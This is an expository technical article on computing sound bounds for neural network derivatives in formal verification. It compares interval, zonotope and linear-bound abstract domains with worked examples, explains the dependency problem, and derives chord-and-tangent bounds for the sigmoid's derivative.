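# Tight bounds on derivatives in neural network verification

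## What is being bounded and with what tools

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement at every input in some region. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, while a proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. The most familiar requirement is that the output stays the same under small changes to the input, as when an image classifier keeps its answer after every pixel shifts slightly. Other requirements concern the derivative, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. Verifying them means determining how large or small the derivative can be over a box, a region in which each input varies freely between its own lower and upper limits.

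For a network f with a single output, the derivative is a list of partial derivatives, one per input. With several outputs, these lists stack into a matrix, the Jacobian. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, looks for two numbers per entry, lᵢ and uᵢ, such that lᵢ ≤ ∂f/∂xᵢ ≤ uᵢ at every point of the box. Finding the best possible pair usually takes too much computation. Even questions about the network's outputs, rather than its derivatives, are hard. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that finding the smallest input change that flips a classifier's answer is NP-complete for networks built on the ReLU function, max(0, z). One exact solver can need several hours for a ReLU network of 300 neurons. Practical verifiers therefore compute a pair that is wider than necessary but never too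 narrow.

### Three properties that reduce to the question

Suppose a verifier has shown that |∂f/∂xᵢ| ≤ Mᵢ throughout the box. Moving from one point of the box to another then changes the output by at most M₁|Δx₁| + … + Mₙ|Δxₙ|, which is at most M₁ + … + Mₙ times the largest change in any single input. So M₁ + … + Mₙ is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change within the box. In classification, if the top class's score exceeds another class's score by m, and the difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then no input change smaller than m/L that stays inside the box can make the other class's score higher.

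Proving monotonicity requires only the sign of a derivative. If the interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] lies entirely above 0, the output rises with input i everywhere in the box, and if it lies entirely below 0, the output falls. In *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023) use this test to prove that the temperature in a simple climate model after twelve time steps rises with the starting temperature, for a range of starting temperatures and atmospheric conditions. If the interval contains 0, the test is inconclusive, because the true derivative may still keep one sign.

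The last property comes from control engineering. To show that a controller steers a system to rest, engineers look for a certificate, an energy-like function V of the system's state x that decreases along every path the system can take. If g(x) is the velocity of the state under the controller, V changes at the rate ∇V(x) · g(x). In its simplest form, the condition is that this product is negative everywhere in the box except close to the resting point. When V is a neural network, the verifier has to bound the network's derivative multiplied by another function. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full versions, the Lyapunov and barrier conditions.

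All of this assumes that the derivative exists. A ReLU network has kinks where it is not differentiable, and at those points the Clarke Jacobian, a set of matrices, replaces the single Jacobian matrix.

### Computing with sets

Abstract interpretation is the standard way to get such bounds. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, introduced it for computer programs as a common framework for analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. It also applies to neural networks because a network is a short program without loops. According to LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, all modern verifiers use some version of it, either alone or inside a branch-and-bound search, which splits the region and bounds each part.

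The idea is to run the program once on a description of a set, in place of infinitely many runs on single inputs. Let X be a set of possible values of the program's variables. An operation f sends X to its image, f(X) = {f(x) : x in X}. Such sets soon take on shapes that no computer can store, so the verifier works with abstract elements, which are finite descriptions such as "x lies between 1 and 3". The concretization function γ gives the meaning of a description: γ(a) is the set of all concrete values that the element a allows. For each operation f the verifier also needs an abstract transformer, f#, that turns a description of the inputs into a description of the outputs. The transformer is sound if, for every abstract element a,

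f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

Applying the actual operation to any concrete value that the input description allows gives a result that the output description allows. The output description may allow other values too, and usually does.

The method scales to whole networks because composition preserves soundness. If f# and g# are sound for f and g, then g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))), so applying f# and then g# is sound for g ∘ f. A designer can therefore prove each transformer sound once and combine them freely. However, over-approximation also accumulates from step to step, and the definition of soundness doesn't limit it, since even a transformer that always returns the set of all real numbers is sound.

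If the final description satisfies the requirement, every concrete run does too. If it does not, the requirement may be false, or the description may be too coarse to prove it. Cousot's online introduction, *Abstract Interpretation*, calls a failure caused by coarseness a false alarm and adds that, for programs in general, no tool can avoid false alarms altogether because the underlying problem is undecidable.

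The definition is stated for real numbers, but computers round their results. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, account for this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. LeCates and Wu's tool, like other leading verifiers, skips this step, so they describe its guarantees as holding modulo floating-point rounding.

### Three ways to describe a set

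An abstract domain is a choice of description. Three of them matter here, and a small example shows how they differ. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and one neuron that first forms a weighted sum and then applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ):

```
z = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 2
y = σ(z)
f = y − 0.1·x1
```

Here z is the neuron's pre-activation. The last line represents a later layer that uses both the neuron's output and an input directly, as residual networks do. The exact range of y is [0.731, 0.953] and that of f is [0.780, 0.981]. These ranges and those below are rounded outward so that they stay sound.

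Intervals are the simplest domain. Each variable gets a lower and an upper limit, and γ(a) is the box of all combinations. The weighted sum gives z between 1 and 3. The sigmoid always increases, so y lies between σ(1) and σ(3), which is exact. On the last line, the method subtracts the range of 0.1·x₁, which is [−0.1, 0.1], from the range of y as if the two were unrelated, and gets [0.631, 1.053]. No input can reach the lower limit, because it combines the smallest y, which occurs only at x₁ = −1, with the value x₁ = 1.

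A zonotope keeps track of such connections. It writes each variable as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging from −1 to 1, and different variables may share symbols. The set γ(a) contains the joint values of all variables as the symbols run through their ranges. Here x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so z = 2 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂, with no loss at all, since zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly. The sigmoid does cause a loss. For a pre-activation between l and u, the transformer of Singh and colleagues encloses the curve between two parallel lines:

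```
y  = λ·z + μ1 + μ2·ε_new
λ  = min(σ'(l), σ'(u))
μ1 = (σ(u) + σ(l) − λ·(u + l)) / 2
μ2 = (σ(u) − σ(l) − λ·(u − l)) / 2
```

The approximation is sound because the slope σ′ rises up to z = 0 and falls afterwards, so on any interval it is smallest at an endpoint and never drops below λ. Hence σ(z) − λz never decreases, and its values lie between those at l and u, which are μ1 − μ2 and μ1 + μ2. In the example, λ ≈ 0.0452 and y ≈ 0.8418 + 0.0226ε₁ − 0.0226ε₂ + 0.0656ε₃, where ε₃ is a new symbol that covers the approximation error. Subtracting 0.1·x₁ now means subtracting 0.1ε₁, part of which cancels with the 0.0226ε₁ in y, so f lies in [0.676, 1.008]. Multiplying two variables, unlike adding them, also requires an approximation and a new symbol.

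The domain of linear bounds drops the demand that the two lines be parallel. Each variable has a lower and an upper linear function of earlier variables, and γ(a) contains all points that satisfy every one of these inequalities. Two groups arrived at this analysis at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues named theirs CROWN, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, named theirs DeepPoly. LeCates and Wu treat the two as equivalent, though the original papers choose some lines differently. For the sigmoid, DeepPoly's choice depends on where the pre-activation lies. If l > 0 the curve bends downward over the whole range, so the straight line joining its two endpoints runs below it and serves as the lower bound. If u ≤ 0 the curve bends upward and the joining line serves as the upper bound. In every other case the line starts from the endpoint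 in question and has the cautious slope λ from above. In the example,

0.6203 + 0.1108z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.8170 + 0.0452z for z between 1 and 3.

CROWN allows any tangent as the upper line when l > 0, since a curve that bends downward lies below all its tangents. The tangent at z = 2 is 0.6708 + 0.1050z.

| Description | Range of y | Range of f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.731, 0.953] | [0.631, 1.053] |
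| Zonotope | [0.731, 0.953] | [0.676, 1.008] |
| Linear bounds, DeepPoly's lines | [0.731, 0.953] | [0.741, 1.008] |
| Linear bounds, upper line tangent at z = 2 | [0.731, 0.986] | [0.741, 0.981] |
| Exact | [0.731, 0.953] | [0.780, 0.981] |

The two rows for linear bounds show that "tight" depends on the measure used. DeepPoly's upper line gives the better limit for y. The tangent overshoots at z = 3, but it encloses less area above the curve and gives the exact upper limit for f. Paulsen and Wang (2022) explain in *LinSyn* that the ideal measure would be the width of the final output range, but that this involves every neuron in the network and is impractical to optimize. Designers instead use a local measure, typically the area or volume under the bounding function, which works well as a rule of thumb. DeepPoly also requires the lines to stay within a numerical interval stored for each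 variable, which rules out the tangent at z = 2.

### Substituting linear bounds backward

The figures for f in the table come from substitution. To bound f = y − 0.1·x₁ from below, replace y by its lower line and then z by its definition:

f ≥ 0.6203 + 0.1108z − 0.1x₁ ≈ 0.8418 − 0.0446x₁ − 0.0554x₂.

Numbers replace the inputs only at this step, after both occurrences of x₁ are in one formula, so those occurrences partly cancel. The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it is about 0.7418.

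In a larger network the same step runs from the output back to the inputs, one layer at a time, and the sign of each coefficient decides which line to use. Let Lⱼ and Uⱼ be the lower and upper lines of neuron yⱼ. A lower bound on w₁y₁ + … + wₖyₖ uses Lⱼ wherever wⱼ is positive and Uⱼ wherever wⱼ is negative, because a negative coefficient turns the largest value of yⱼ into the smallest contribution:

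Σ wⱼyⱼ ≥ Σ ( max(wⱼ, 0)·Lⱼ + min(wⱼ, 0)·Uⱼ ).

For an upper bound, L and U change places. Once only inputs remain, the bound has the form a·x + b. Its minimum over a box is found by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative one to its upper limit. For a ball of radius r around a point x₀ in the p-norm, Zhang and colleagues give the minimum as a·x₀ + b − r‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

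The DeepPoly paper by Singh and colleagues includes an example of a ReLU network with both positive and negative weights. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The linear bounds for x₅ = max(0, x₃) are 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1, and x₆ = max(0, x₄) has the same bounds in terms of x₄. For the sum x₇ = x₅ + x₆ in the next layer, adding the intervals of x₅ and x₆ gives an upper limit of 4. Substituting their linear upper bounds instead gives x₇ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, which is closer to the true maximum of 2. For the difference x₈ = x₅ − x₆, x₆ has a negative weight, so the lower bound combines the lower bound of x₅ with the upper bound of x₆, which gives x₈ ≥ −0.5x₄ − 1.

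The effect is stronger at the output. Singh and colleagues want to prove that the first output always exceeds the second. Bounding the two outputs separately gives [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], so their difference could be anywhere between −1 and 5.5, which is not enough for a proof. When they treat the difference as one more variable and substitute all the way back to the inputs, they find that it lies between 1 and 4, so the first output is always larger.

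Each line depends on the range of its neuron's pre-activation, so a verifier has to find these ranges first. In the usual order that LeCates and Wu describe, a quick forward pass with intervals gives rough ranges, backward passes from the hidden layers tighten them, and a final backward pass bounds the output. Li and colleagues note that one such pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation, so a graphics processor can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once. The lines can also be tuned, since for a ReLU whose input can have either sign, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best final bound, and it underlies the top two tools in the two most recent verification competitions that LeCates and Wu discuss.

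### Automatic differentiation

The bounds so far are on the network's values. To bound its derivatives in the same way, a verifier needs a program that computes them, which automatic differentiation provides. It applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the original program, and the resulting derivatives are exact except for rounding error. It can work in forward or reverse mode.

Forward mode carries a derivative along with every value. A common implementation uses dual numbers, which have the form a + bδ with δ² = 0. The real part a holds the value and the dual part b the derivative. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes them as truncated Taylor series. Multiplying two of them reproduces the product rule:

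(a₁ + b₁δ)(a₂ + b₂δ) = a₁a₂ + (a₁b₂ + b₁a₂)δ.

To differentiate the example network with respect to x₁ at the point (0, 0), set the dual part of x₁ to 1 and that of x₂ to 0, and run the program:

```
x1 = (0, 1)        x2 = (0, 0)
z  = (2, 0.5)
y  = (σ(2), σ'(2)·0.5)      ≈ (0.8808, 0.0525)
f  = (0.8808, 0.0525 − 0.1) = (0.8808, −0.0475)
```

So ∂f/∂x₁ ≈ −0.0475 there. The derivative with respect to x₂ takes a second run with the other starting values.

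Reverse mode first runs the original program and stores the intermediate values. It then moves from the output back to the inputs and computes v̄, the derivative of the output with respect to v, for each variable v. At each step, it multiplies the derivative arriving from the output side, called the upstream gradient, by the next local derivative. In the example, f̄ = 1, so ȳ = 1 and z̄ = σ′(2)·ȳ ≈ 0.1050. A single backward pass then gives both partial derivatives, x̄₁ = 0.5·z̄ − 0.1 ≈ −0.0475 and x̄₂ = −0.5·z̄ ≈ −0.0525.

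A full Jacobian for m inputs and n outputs takes m passes in forward mode and n in reverse mode, so the more efficient mode depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. One forward-mode pass takes about twice as much time and memory as a plain evaluation, according to *Second-Order Forward-Mode Automatic Differentiation for Optimization* (2024). Reverse mode suits network training, which has one loss value and many weights, but its memory use grows with the number of intermediate variables. Mixing the modes can take less computation than using either alone, though finding the best mixture is NP-complete, according to *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018).

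Abstract interpretation applies directly to the derivative computation, which is itself a program and can be run on sets. In the example, z lies between 1 and 3, where σ′ falls from 0.1967 to 0.0451. Hence ∂f/∂x₁ = 0.5σ′(z) − 0.1 lies in [−0.0775, −0.0016], and ∂f/∂x₂ = −0.5σ′(z) lies in [−0.0984, −0.0225]. Neither interval contains 0, so f decreases in both inputs throughout the box. The largest absolute values add up to 0.1759, which bounds the local Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues apply the same principle to full-sized networks by adding a gradient node for each operation to the network's graph of operations, then bounding the enlarged graph with the same linear relaxations as before.

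The example is easy because its derivative contains a single nonlinear operation, σ′, and everything else is addition and multiplication by constants. Larger programs are less kind. In the notation of Laurel and colleagues, where `.real` is a variable's value and `.dual` its derivative, the three main rules of calculus become these program lines:

| Original line | Line that computes the derivative | Nonlinear operations added |
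|---|---|---|
| `y = f(x)` (chain rule) | `y.dual = f'(x.real) * x.dual` | 2: a call to f′ and a multiplication |
| `y = a * b` (product rule) | `y.dual = a.real * b.dual + a.dual * b.real` | 2 multiplications |
| `y = a / b` (quotient rule) | `y.dual = (a.dual * b.real - a.real * b.dual) / (b.real * b.real)` | 4: two multiplications, a square and a division |

Sums and multiplication by fixed weights add no new patterns. Reverse mode has the same patterns in a different order. For y = f(x), the backward pass adds f′(x)·ȳ to x̄, and for y = a·b, it adds b·ȳ to ā and a·ȳ to b̄. In a plain feedforward network the weights are constants, so only the chain rule matters, once for every neuron. The product rule matters in networks that multiply two activations, such as LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

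The count for the chain rule is a minimum, since f′ may itself contain several operations. For example, the sigmoid's derivative, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and the derivative of x⁴, 4x³, both contain multiplications. Laurel and colleagues put the number of nonlinear operations in a derivative program at two to five times the number in the original. In their climate model, a single time step evaluates (Q(1 − α) − eT⁴)/R, where T is the temperature and the other letters are physical parameters. Its derivative takes three multiplications for the fourth power, two for the product with e and four nonlinear operations for the division by R. The total is nine nonlinear operations per step, or 108 over the twelve steps of the monotonicity proof.

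## Why bounding one operation at a time loses precision

The derivative of the sigmoid is σ′(x) = s(1 − s), where s = σ(x). The example in the previous section treated σ′ as a single operation whose shape is known, but a program that applies the rules of calculus mechanically computes it with a subtraction and a multiplication. For x between −1 and 1, s and 1 − s both lie between 0.2689 and 0.7311. Interval multiplication takes the product of the two lower limits and the product of the two upper limits, which gives [0.0723, 0.5345]. The true range is [0.1966, 0.2500], because σ′ peaks at x = 0 and falls to 0.1966 at x = ±1. The computed interval is about 8.7 times as wide as the true range.

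### The dependency problem

Both interval operations are exact on their own. Precision is lost for the same reason as in y − 0.1·x₁ in the previous section, because intervals do not record how quantities are related. To reach 0.5345, both s and 1 − s would have to equal 0.7311, but they always add up to 1. Interval analysts call this the dependency problem. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) attributes it to treating several occurrences of one variable as distinct variables. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) point out an extreme case in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, where x − x evaluates to [−3, 3] for x in [2, 5].

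Splitting the region narrows the computed interval but does not always reduce the ratio of its width to that of the true range. Stolfi and de Figueiredo bound x(10 − x) for x in [3, 5] and get an interval 5 times too wide. For x in [3.9, 4.1] the interval is much narrower, but still 5 times too wide. Near the peak of σ′, the ratio rises from 8.7 to 80 when x is restricted to [−0.1, 0.1], where the interval product is [0.2256, 0.2757] and the true range is [0.2493, 0.2500]. The upper limit approaches the true maximum as the pieces shrink, so branch and bound eventually succeeds, but it needs more pieces than it would with a better bound.

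A better remedy, where it is available, is to rewrite the expression. By a theorem of Ramon Moore from 1966, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous expression in which each variable occurs only once. Completing the square does this here:

s(1 − s) = 1/4 − (s − 1/2)².

Now s − 1/2 lies in [−0.2311, 0.2311], its square in [0, 0.0534], and the result in [0.1966, 0.2500], which is exact. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta note in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* that this works for every quadratic in one variable, provided squaring counts as its own operation. If the program multiplies s − 1/2 by itself instead, interval arithmetic again treats the two factors as unrelated, so the lower bound on their product falls to −0.0534 and the upper bound on the result rises to 0.3034.

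Turner and Nowotny (2021) observe in *Arpra* that complicated expressions usually cannot be rewritten so that each variable occurs only once. In the quotient rule, (a′b − ab′)/b², the denominator b occurs three times. Completing the square in 1/b removes that repetition but makes a′ and the product ab′ occur more than once. Kosheleva and colleagues prove that for some expressions, such as x₁³ − x₁x₂, no rewriting can work. If x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ is a fixed number between 1 and 3, the smallest value is −2(x₂/3)^(3/2), which contains a square root. Interval addition, multiplication and integer powers compute their bounds from rational formulas, and no combination of those formulas produces a square root.

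Software can search for ways to rewrite an expression that give tighter bounds. *Combining E-Graphs with Abstract Interpretation* (2022) describes a method that generates many equivalent forms of an expression with 39 rewrite rules, stores them together, and intersects their intervals. The intersection is sound because each form's interval is sound, and it can be tighter than any single interval because the best lower and upper limits may come from different forms.

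Computing the exact range of an expression is easy when each variable occurs once, but Lorkowski's *On Computational Complexity of Fuzzy and Interval Computations* proves that it is NP-hard when variables may occur twice. So no algorithm can handle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Kreinovich and Kosheleva's *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard* shows that the problem stays NP-hard even if the interval may be up to k times too wide, for any k. These results concern polynomials with any number of variables. The range of a fixed expression in two variables can still be easy to find. For example, ordinary calculus gives the range of x₁³ − x₁x₂.

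### How the loss grows along a chain

The next operation in a derivative program multiplies σ′(x) by the upstream gradient y. If y varies freely between −1 and 1, the exact range of σ′(x)·y is [−0.25, 0.25], but the interval computation gives [−0.5345, 0.5345]. Laurel and colleagues illustrate their method with the same expression over the same box. The interval limits are about 2.138 times the exact ones, and this factor matters more than the earlier 8.7 because a Lipschitz bound uses the largest absolute value.

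Consider a chain of n neurons with one input and one output each. The derivative of the whole chain is the product of n factors wσ′(z), where w is a weight and z a pre-activation. Three assumptions make the growth easy to calculate:

- Every pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1], and the verifier knows this.
- The weights are fixed numbers, so they scale the true and the computed bound equally.
- The comparison is between the largest absolute values, with the exact range of σ′ used at each neuron on one side and the interval product on the other.

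The ratio is then 2.138ⁿ, which is about 45 for five neurons and about 2,000 for ten. With pre-activations in [−0.1, 0.1], the factor per neuron is only 1.10, and the ratio for ten neurons is about 2.7. With very wide ranges, the factor per neuron approaches 4. Stolfi and de Figueiredo describe the same pattern for interval arithmetic in general, where the overestimation factors of the individual steps in a chained computation tend to multiply.

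A concrete chain satisfies all three assumptions. Start with z₁ = x and let each neuron compute

zₖ₊₁ = w·σ(zₖ) − w/2, with w ≈ 4.328.

This weight maps [−1, 1] onto itself. At x = 0 every pre-activation is 0, so all ten local derivatives are at their highest, and at x = 1 every pre-activation is 1, so all ten are at their lowest. The derivative of z₁₁ with respect to x therefore has the exact range [0.199, 2.199]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.000009, 4384]. The positive lower bound still proves that the chain is increasing, but the upper bound is too loose to be useful as a Lipschitz bound.

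### The standard zonotope product

Since zonotopes record how variables are related, they should suffer less. Their multiplication rule comes from affine arithmetic, the method of calculating with centres and noise symbols that Stolfi and de Figueiredo present. Take two variables with the same list of symbols, where a coefficient may be 0:

```
x = x0 + x1·ε1 + … + xn·εn
y = y0 + y1·ε1 + … + yn·εn

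x·y = x0·y0 + Σ (x0·yi + y0·xi)·εi + (Σ|xi|)·(Σ|yi|)·ε_new
```

The constant and the terms with a single symbol are exact. The product of the two sums of noise terms is quadratic, so a zonotope cannot represent it exactly. The rule instead bounds each sum by its largest absolute value, multiplies the two bounds, and uses the result as the coefficient of a new symbol.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo multiply x = 30 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ by y = 20 + 3ε₁ + ε₃. The zonotope rule gives 600 + 10ε₁ + 40ε₂ + 30ε₃ + 24ε₄, which has the range [496, 704]. The exact range is [528, 675], and interval arithmetic gives [384, 864]. The interval result is wider than the zonotope's mostly because the two ε₁ contributions, −80 and +90, nearly cancel in the zonotope, while the interval computation adds their magnitudes.

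The sigmoid's derivative benefits in the same way. The transformer from the previous section gives s ≈ 0.5 + 0.1966ε₁ + 0.0344ε₂, and 1 − s has the same ε₁ and ε₂ coefficients with opposite signs. These terms cancel in the product, leaving 0.25 + 0.0534ε₃, or [0.1966, 0.3034]. The lower limit is exact. The upper limit is too high because the rule allows the leftover term −(s − 1/2)² to be positive.

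The same weakness makes the rule worse than intervals for a simple square. Let x lie in [0, 2], so that x = 1 + ε₁. Then

x·x = 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂,

which ranges over [−2, 4]. The true range is [0, 4], and plain interval multiplication finds it. The new symbol ε₂ stands for ε₁², which is never negative, but the rule lets it go down to −1. A special transformer for squares could use 0 ≤ ε₁² ≤ 1 and would get 1.5 + 2ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, but even this has a lower limit of −1, because two parallel lines cannot enclose a parabola without dipping below it. Turner and Nowotny report that affine products are most likely to be wider than interval products when the two factors have few symbols in common, since little can then cancel.

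### Why tighter intervals do not repair the product

An obvious response is to run both analyses and intersect the ranges after each operation. For x² this gives [0, 4]. However, the intersection changes only the stored interval and leaves the centre and the coefficients as they were. The next zonotope multiplication reads those coefficients, so it proceeds as if x² could still be −2. Suppose the program multiplies x² by another variable v = 1 + ε₃, which lies in [0, 2]. The product is

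1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + 3ε₄,

with the range [−6, 8], although the stored intervals [0, 4] and [0, 2] imply [0, 8]. Laurel and colleagues name this as a separate advantage of their joint bounds, which take the input ranges as data and so profit from any improvement in them.

Turner and Nowotny's library recovers part of the loss by reducing the coefficient of the newest symbol when the interval shows it is larger than necessary. This is safe because no other variable uses the symbol yet. It does not help with x², because a range centred on 1 must extend down to −2 to reach 4.

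For the chain of ten neurons, the methods compare as follows, with all limits rounded outward:

| Method | σ′(x) | σ′(x)·y | Derivative of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.0723, 0.5345] | [−0.5345, 0.5345] | [0.000009, 4384] |
| Zonotopes, standard product | [0.1966, 0.3034] | [−0.3034, 0.3034] | [−10.84, 15.24] |
| Both, intersected after each operation | [0.1966, 0.3034] | [−0.3034, 0.3034] | [0.199, 15.24] |
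| Exact | [0.1966, 0.2500] | [−0.2500, 0.2500] | [0.199, 2.199] |

Zonotopes reduce the upper limit from 4384 to 15.24, but from the fourth neuron on they cannot prove that the derivative is positive, whereas intervals can. Intersecting the two gives the exact lower limit, which again proves that the derivative is positive. The upper limit remains about 7 times too high because each neuron still inflates it by a factor of 0.3034/0.25 ≈ 1.21.

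### What the extra noise symbols cost

An operation loses information whenever it adds a new symbol. Stolfi and de Figueiredo explain that the new symbol is a function of the older ones, but the zonotope does not record this, so later operations treat it as an independent source of variation. They measure this loss by the size of the new symbol's coefficient.

The symbols also take time and memory. A variable that depends on n symbols needs n coefficients, and each operation on it has to process all of them. If every operation adds a symbol, the total work can grow with the square of the number of operations. Some symbols come from computing the network's values. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), each ReLU whose input can have either sign adds one. Computing the derivatives adds more. The chain rule for a fourth power gives 4x³·y, which adds three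 symbols with standard multiplication but one with a joint bound. Laurel and colleagues measured the effect on a chemical model in which a neural network supplies the reaction rates. Bounding its derivatives over 16 time steps took 81 seconds with standard zonotopes and 47 with joint bounds, although each joint bound takes more work to construct. They found that the noise symbols were the main bottleneck.

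Verifiers can limit the number of symbols by merging them. In an example by Turner and Nowotny, a variable has the terms 1.5ε₁, 8ε₂, 2ε₃, −4ε₄ and ε₅. Replacing the terms in ε₁, ε₃ and ε₄ with a single term 7.5ε₆ leaves the variable's range unchanged. But if another variable also contains ε₁, the ε₁ terms in the two variables can no longer cancel. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes such reductions as normal practice, using heuristics to choose which symbols to replace. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) instead keeps products such as ε₁ε₂ as separate terms. This suits multiplication better, but n symbols have n(n + 1)/2 such products, counting squares.

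### Three losses with different remedies

The examples so far lose precision because a variable appears more than once within one rule. The factors s and 1 − s come from the same x, and the three occurrences of b in the quotient rule come from the same denominator. A joint bound removes this loss by treating the whole expression f′(x)·y as one function of x and y and finding its extreme values over the box given by their ranges. The resulting interval is exact for that box. Linear joint bounds still need some slack because the expression is curved, but they no longer allow for combinations of values that the expression rules out. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* calls combining operations in this way a standard optimization in program analysis.

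A box itself loses precision because it lets x and y vary independently, while a network usually has some **correlation between the local derivative and the upstream gradient**. Suppose the output is s²/2, where s = σ(x) is the neuron's value, so the upstream gradient y equals s. For x in [−1, 1], the best possible bound over the box of x and y is [0.0528, 0.1828]. Its upper limit is the product of σ′ = 0.25, which occurs only at x = 0, and s = 0.7311, which occurs only at x = 1. The true range of s·σ′(x) is [0.0528, 0.1482]. No joint bound that uses only the ranges of x and y can close this gap.

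The loss from **correlation between layers** has the same cause but builds up with network depth. The pre-activations of different layers all depend on the same input, and the local derivatives of two neurons may peak at different inputs. Multiplying their separate maxima then gives a value that no input produces, even if the bound for each neuron is exact. The chain of ten neurons showed no such loss because all its local derivatives peak at x = 0.

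To reduce either correlation loss, the verifier has to keep the link to the network's input. It passes on linear bounds or a zonotope that express y in terms of the input, rather than a range for y, and substitutes them into a linear bound on f′(x)·y. Contributions from the same input can then partly cancel, as they did for values in the previous section. The joint bounds of Laurel and colleagues allow this for their linear part, but Laurel and colleagues compute the error allowance over the full box, including pairs of x and y that never occur together. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended the verifier α,β-CROWN to carry linear bounds through the Jacobian, which required new linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid.

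## Straight-line bounds for the derivative of an activation function

To carry linear bounds through a Jacobian, a verifier needs two lines at every neuron, one below the derivative σ′ and one above it, that hold for all pre-activations between known limits l and u. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) used such lines for networks trained to solve differential equations. Li and colleagues' 2025 work on stabilizing controllers shows how to construct them for the bell-shaped derivatives of the sigmoid and tanh. This construction bounds only the one-variable function σ′. Multiplying by the upstream gradient is a separate step, and the derivative of ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1, needs other methods.

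### Where the bell changes its curvature

Write p(x) = σ′(x) = s(1 − s), where s = σ(x). Differentiating twice gives

```
p'(x)  = p·(1 − 2s)
p''(x) = p·(1 − 6p)
```

The curve is concave (bends downward) where p is above 1/6 and convex (bends upward) where p is below 1/6. Its inflection points are where s = (3 ± √3)/6, which means x = ±ln(2 + √3) ≈ ±1.317. We call the positive inflection point c.

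Bounds on the derivative of tanh follow from bounds on p, because tanh′(x) = 4p(2x). If the line az + b bounds p(z) for z in [2l, 2u], then 8ax + 4b bounds tanh′(x) for x in [l, u]. The inflection points of tanh′ are half as far from 0 as those of p, at about ±0.658.

The bell is also symmetric about 0, so the verifier only needs separate rules for intervals where l + u ≥ 0. If l + u is negative, the verifier bounds p on the mirrored interval [−u, −l] and reverses the sign of both slopes. From here on, we therefore assume that u is at least as far from 0 as l.

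### The case analysis

The recipe uses only chords and tangents. The chord is the line through the curve's two endpoints, (l, p(l)) and (u, p(u)).

| Position of the interval | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ c (concave) | chord | tangent at any point of [l, u] |
| l ≥ c (convex) | tangent at any point of [l, u] | chord |
| l < c < u (mixed) | chord if u ≤ d_l, otherwise tangent at any point of [d_l, u] | chord if l ≥ d_u, otherwise tangent at any point of [0, d_u] |

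Here d_l is the point to the right of c whose tangent passes through the left endpoint (l, p(l)), and d_u is the point between 0 and c whose tangent passes through the right endpoint (u, p(u)). CROWN treats the sigmoid itself similarly when the pre-activation range includes 0.

**Concave and convex intervals.** On an interval where p is concave, its chord lies below the curve and its tangents lie above it. Subtracting a line from p leaves a concave function, which is smallest at one of the endpoints. The difference between p and its chord is 0 at both endpoints, so it is never negative. The difference between p and a tangent has slope 0 at the tangent point, so it reaches its maximum there, and that maximum is 0. On convex intervals, the chord lies above the curve and the tangents lie below it, by the same argument.

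**Mixed intervals, lower line.** The tangent at d has height p(d) + p′(d)(l − d) at l. As d moves right from c, this height changes at the rate p″(d)(l − d), which is negative. The height starts above p(l) and tends to 0, so it equals p(l) at exactly one point, d_l. The tangent at any d in [d_l, u] therefore has height at most p(l) at l.

- To the right of c the curve is convex, so the tangent lies below it.
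- At l the tangent is no higher than p(l), by the choice of d.
- If l is negative, the curve rises from l to 0 while the line falls, so the line stays below.
- On the remaining stretch, from l or 0 (whichever is larger) to c, the curve is concave and the line is below it at both ends, hence also in between.

If u ≤ d_l, the tangent at u passes through or above (l, p(l)), so the curve at u falls at least as steeply as the chord. It falls even more steeply between c and u. Moving left from u, the curve therefore rises at least as fast as the chord and stays above it as far as c. The chord never slopes upward when u is at least as far from 0 as l, so the last two steps of the list cover the rest of the interval.

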